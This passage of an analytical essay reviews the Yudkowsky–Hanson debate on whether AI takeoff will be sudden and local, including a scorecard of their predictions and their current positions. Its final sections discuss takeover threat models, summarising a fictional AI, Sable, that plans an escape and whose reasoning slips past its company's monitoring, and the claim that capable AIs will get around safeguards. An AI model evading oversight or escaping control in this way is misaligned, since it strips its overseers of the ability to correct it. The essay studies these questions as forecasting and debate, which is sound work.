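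Byrnes expects that curve to be extremely steep. A language model starts by imitating human writing, he argues, so it can be useful long before it can work things out for itself. An algorithm that learned mostly from its own experience would have no such head start. It would look unimpressive until it could understand the world well, and by then it would need little further work to surpass people. He guesses that it would take zero to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence.

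People learn from far less data than language models need, so a better algorithm probably exists. There is also evidence that a new design can matter more than gradualists assume. In 2021 Christiano guessed that a carefully tuned LSTM, an older kind of network, would need only about three times as much computing power as a transformer. Gundlach's team later measured a gap that grew with scale, reaching 29 times, although their LSTMs may have been less carefully tuned than the ones he had in mind.

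The guess of 30 person-years has much less support. Deep learning took decades to go from its first working examples to AlexNet. And if the remaining work were that small, a rival company with thousands of automated researchers might finish it within days of learning the main idea. Byrnes's argument makes a sudden break more plausible, but one project would pull far ahead of the others only if it kept that idea secret.

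### Smooth so far

Yudkowsky conceded in 2021 that deep learning had scaled and generalized "much faster and earlier" than he had argued to Hanson. He took this as a reason to expect more extremes, and he never claimed to know much about the period before the predicted break in progress. So steady progress up to now is weaker evidence against him than it looks.

How weak this evidence is depends on where he puts the threshold. Suppose someone thinks a break and a smooth path are equally likely, and that a break is equally likely to come in any of ten stretches of progress. If six stretches pass smoothly, the chance of a break falls from 50% to 29%. If the break could come only in the last stretch, the chance would still be 50% after nine smooth ones.

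Yudkowsky did describe an AI that he was confident would be past the threshold for a foom. It would be well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann and able to think at high speed, read its own code and experiment on copies of itself. He thought a weaker AI might be past the threshold too. AI in late 2026 has some of these abilities. It proves theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove, and it works on the code that trains its successors. But it still needs people for the most important parts of AI research, so it hasn't clearly reached the level he described.

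A takeoff could also fail Christiano's test even if every model were only slightly better than the one before. The pace of AI research at Anthropic has probably doubled, while world output is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year needed to double in four years. If companies fully automated AI research within the next few years, there might be no time for a four-year doubling first.

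## Who predicted better, and what do the two debaters say now?

Hanson probably did a little better than Yudkowsky on the predictions that people can already check, according to the most thorough attempt to score the debate. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn published this scorecard, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, on the forum LessWrong in 2023. Several commenters disputed its verdicts, and some thought Yudkowsky had won.

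### The scorecard

1a3orn took every prediction from the debate's ebook, to avoid hunting for statements that suited one side, and kept only those on which strong evidence had since come in. For each one, 1a3orn asked whether events would have been more surprising to someone who believed Hanson or to someone who believed Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky takes the "yes" side of every prediction in the table.

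| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach to AI | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, narrowly, since both men were very unsure about dates |
| AIs won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements in one AI project won't help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
| Human knowledge matters little compared with the right architecture | Unclear, with a slight edge to Hanson if language models lead to general AI |
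| Simple architectures will work well in many fields | Unclear, because Yudkowsky probably didn't predict it |

Hanson predicted better in three of the five clear cases, but two of those three predictions are nearly the same. If they count as one, the two debaters are tied.

Counting wins is crude because some outcomes should change our minds much more than others. Suppose Hanson gave AI a 45% chance of arriving before emulations and Yudkowsky gave it 65%. If AI does come first, the odds that Yudkowsky is the better forecaster rise by a factor of only 1.4 (65/45). If Hanson had said 5%, they would rise by a factor of 13. Neither man gave numbers for most of these predictions, so readers have to guess how surprised each should have been. 1a3orn thought the prediction about computing power deserved somewhat more weight than the one about Cyc, but granted that someone who weighted Cyc heavily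 could call the result a tie.

One commenter thought Cyc should count for more. The commenter argued that Hanson had admired Cyc because he expected intelligence to need a lot of separate engineering for different skills, and that this view implied deep learning shouldn't work at all. 1a3orn replied that this could easily earn Yudkowsky another point, under the heading of human knowledge. The scorecard also leaves out one of Hanson's clearest misses, his prediction that AIs able to use Cyc's knowledge would come well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing.

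Another commenter thought Hanson was right about Cyc, arguing that hand-written programs were slow but still the only route to real intelligence, and that language models were impressive toys. That position is very hard to defend now that neural networks have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

### Can two models share what they know?

The verdict on sharing surprised readers most. 1a3orn had pointed out that developers often reuse parts of trained networks and can merge two versions of an image model by averaging their weights. One commenter objected that developers can't transfer knowledge between two language models this way, and can only train each on the other's answers. Another also sided with Yudkowsky, arguing that developers mostly train new systems from scratch and reuse little.

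The commenter cfoster0 replied that averaging also works for language models, provided they started as the same network and shared the early part of their training. The first commenter answered that this rules out most pairs of language models. The condition matters because a network's units have no fixed order. Two networks trained separately may do the same job with their units arranged differently, so averaging them combines unrelated weights.

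Yudkowsky's claim that two AIs' thoughts would be "written in a different language" is close to the truth for separately trained models. But he was wrong to conclude that one AI's gains would stay with that AI, because rivals can acquire them through distillation, which means training their own models on its outputs.

Readers also disagreed about what Yudkowsky had meant by an AI's "source code". 1a3orn took it to mean designs like the transformer, which help everyone who adopts them. A commenter took it to mean the trained weights, where a change that improves one network is useless to another. In 2008 Yudkowsky was thinking of AIs that programmers wrote by hand, so he had no reason to distinguish the two, and we can't tell from the text who is right.

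### How much did computing power matter?

During the debate, Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind roughly as smart as a human's. 1a3orn thought the following years would have astonished anyone who believed him. Between 2012 and 2020, better algorithms made it possible to match AlexNet with 1/44 of the computation, while the computation used in training runs grew more than 10,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for less than 30% of the combined gain.

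One of Yudkowsky's defenders argued that researchers in 2008 would still have needed many years to work out how to use today's AI chips if someone had sent them back in time, but could probably have built a small GPT model within a year if they had been sent the recipe. 1a3orn answered that AlexNet had succeeded by running old methods on graphics cards. Both points seem right. If progress needs both hardware and methods, removing either one stops it, so this kind of thought experiment can't show which contributed more.

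The answer also depends on the period. More recently, computation has grown fourfold a year, and Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency has improved tenfold a year. At those rates, better methods and data account for about 60% of the gain.

Yudkowsky has since blamed the industry's enormous computing budgets on the "cognitive limitations of the researchers". He may be right that cleverer people would have needed far less hardware. But he has replaced a prediction about what would happen with a claim about what a better designer could do, and nothing the industry does can be evidence against that claim.

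### Remembered predictions

Yudkowsky claims to have predicted better than Hanson. In a later discussion with Richard Ngo, he said that reality had turned out "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", because GPT-3 had a simpler design and broader abilities than even he had argued for. He recalled telling Hanson that people design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". 1a3orn searched the ebook for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument, though Yudkowsky may have made it in a comment that the ebook left out. Yudkowsky did say that an AI able to do biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs, but that predicts broad abilities rather than a simple design.

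He also took AlphaGo Zero as proof that accumulated human skill matters little. 1a3orn replied that later programs for the more complicated games StarCraft II and Dota 2 had needed human data to get started. That is true of StarCraft, but OpenAI's Dota program learned by playing against itself, though programmers scripted some of its choices. Language models are better evidence for Hanson on this point.

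Critics of Yudkowsky's record also have trouble choosing examples. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* calls its own list of his mistakes cherry-picked, because the writer wasn't sure these were the predictions that mattered most to Yudkowsky's views.

The fairest short verdict comes from a commenter on 1a3orn's post, who gave Yudkowsky a clear advantage on short timelines and very general designs, and Hanson a clear advantage on computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. The commenter thought it reasonable to postpone judgment on most of the other questions. No item on the scorecard tests whether one AI will outgrow everyone else, because Yudkowsky expected that only at a stage that AI has not clearly reached.

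1a3orn also concluded that Hanson had the better method, which was to rely on ideas with a record of successful predictions. He used economics to predict that AI designs would converge and that improvements would spread. But his two losses, on Cyc and emulations, were guesses about which technology would work, and economics is little help with that. His record is a good reason to trust economists on how an industry will behave, but a much weaker one to trust them on what its engineers will discover.

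### What has Hanson changed?

Hanson still thinks a local foom is very unlikely. In 2014, after reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he wrote that he still couldn't see how one small project could improve software faster than the rest of the world combined. A project that kept its improvements secret would give up the income from selling them. He compared the idea to hearing in the year 1000 that industry is coming and picturing a single blacksmith creating it.

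In the same post, Hanson suggested that ordinary software might rival human abilities "in centuries", though he expected emulations to arrive sooner. His estimate for software now looks far too slow.

Hanson's definition of a local explosion matters more now than it used to. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a version in which a small team with resources that are "tiny on a global scale" finds one big innovation in software design. No leading AI developer fits that description today. If a company that already has a large share of the world's AI chips pulls away from the rest, Hanson could be wrong about locality even if he is right that a small team won't take over the world.

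Hanson has also argued for waiting. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he told AI Impacts that 2019 was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would understand the problem better later and had other uses for their time. In *Foom update*, Hanson (2022) added that people have usually worked out how to control powerful things only once they had concrete examples. For example, nobody in the year 1000 could have usefully planned how to control cars. This argument has weakened, since researchers now have capable AI systems to study.

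*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* responds to a later restatement of Hanson's case, in which he tied the next growth mode less closely to emulations than before and allowed that it might come from "more alien forms" of AI. He thought a decade-long transition would give ordinary software testing plenty of time to reveal AIs with the wrong goals. But he also thought that another, even faster growth mode might follow within a year or two. Testers would have much less time to prepare for it.

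In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander thinks the slow progress of brain emulation has probably made Hanson's position less relevant. The slow progress does undermine Hanson's forecast of what the future will look like, but his case against a runaway leader depends much less on brain emulation, because trade and leaks also affect companies that build language models.

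Hanson has also added conditions for a foom. In a passage quoted in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, he argues that the AI would have to manage enormous internal coordination problems and be an agent with its own goals, not just a tool. The reply there is that training can adjust every part of a network toward one objective, which no firm can do with its employees. That is a good answer for a single network but a weaker one for thousands of agents that have to divide up work.

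In 2024 he took the skeptical side in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira about whether AI might soon cause human extinction. His more recent essay *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* uses "GPT" to mean a general-purpose technology, such as steam or electricity. Those technologies took decades to have a large effect because businesses had to reorganize around them. He still expects AI to transform the economy eventually, but thinks a falling population may pause innovation first.

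This is a good argument against a sudden economic boom from today's AI, but it has little bearing on foom, because an AI that could take over the world wouldn't have to wait for its customers to reorganize. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Hanson's older forecast that growth would speed up enormously within a few years. To hold both views, he has to treat today's AI as an ordinary technology and not as the start of the next growth mode.

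Hanson has been willing to bet on the same view. Before ChatGPT's release, he was willing to bet that OpenAI's GPT models would earn less than a billion dollars from customers by 2025. OpenAI took in several times that in 2024 alone. When a reader of the later essay suggested a bet on unemployment or AI's economic impact at the end of the decade, Hanson said he would bet that neither would "go far out of the usual ranges". Growth in world output has stayed within its usual range so far, but nobody could settle the bet until he defined "far".

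Hanson doubts foom, but he still expects artificial life to conquer the earth eventually and thinks our successors are unlikely to be much like us, as Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. Several of 1a3orn's readers pointed out that many people would call this outcome doom, so it is misleading to compare Hanson's low odds of "doom" with Yudkowsky's high ones.

### Does Yudkowsky still need a foom?

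In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. In *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier objects that this conclusion depends on a fast takeoff, which the book barely explains. She thinks the book's claim that "humanity only gets one shot" makes sense only if the first superintelligence is so different from earlier AI that studying the earlier systems can't help. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff.

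Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defends the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He points out that the AI in its fictional scenario can't improve itself much until it has defeated humanity. The book also says that thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting for the right moment to act, would lead to the same end. Harms thinks Yudkowsky still expects one AI to get ahead if takeoff is extremely fast, but the argument no longer requires it. Yudkowsky had already made a similar point to Hanson in 2008, so his position has changed less than it seems.

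Collier conceded in the comments that she had used "foom" too loosely, but she still thought the story needed a radical break. Its AI, Sable, spends a night thinking with more computing power than any model before it, and by morning has a workable plan to escape. Its reasoning also changes in a way the company's monitoring no longer catches. A commenter replied that earlier models in the story had similar thoughts and lacked only the ability to act on them, and that Sable's three technical advances are about as big as the difference between two real generations of models.

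Collier asked why, if that is right, the lessons of earlier failures would not help to contain Sable. The book's answer is that safeguards are shallow tricks that a capable enough mind will get around. That could happen even if AI improves smoothly, just as a slowly rising river can suddenly overflow a levee. But this doesn't mean engineers can't strengthen the safeguards in time. The book shows that safeguards have often failed, which is far from enough to show that they must fail.

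Yudkowsky's defenders say people will get no second try once there is an AI they can't contain. Critics reply that such a moment may never come, because AIs could gradually take over more of the world's work while people correct their mistakes. But gradual change would help only if people kept the power to make those corrections.

So the book's argument doesn't require a local takeoff, or perhaps even a fast one, but it does require a point beyond which experience with weaker AI is no longer enough. Hanson's arguments about trade and leaks don't address this requirement, because several companies could reach that point within months of one another, each with an AI it couldn't control.

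Yudkowsky's policy proposals also show how his view of computing power has changed. He and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. 1a3orn had already wondered why someone who thinks algorithms are what matter would want to restrict chips. The limit may be so low because better algorithms would let people train the same model with fewer chips. If the computation needed for a given model falls tenfold a year, a training run that takes 20,000 chips today would need only eight in about three and a half years.
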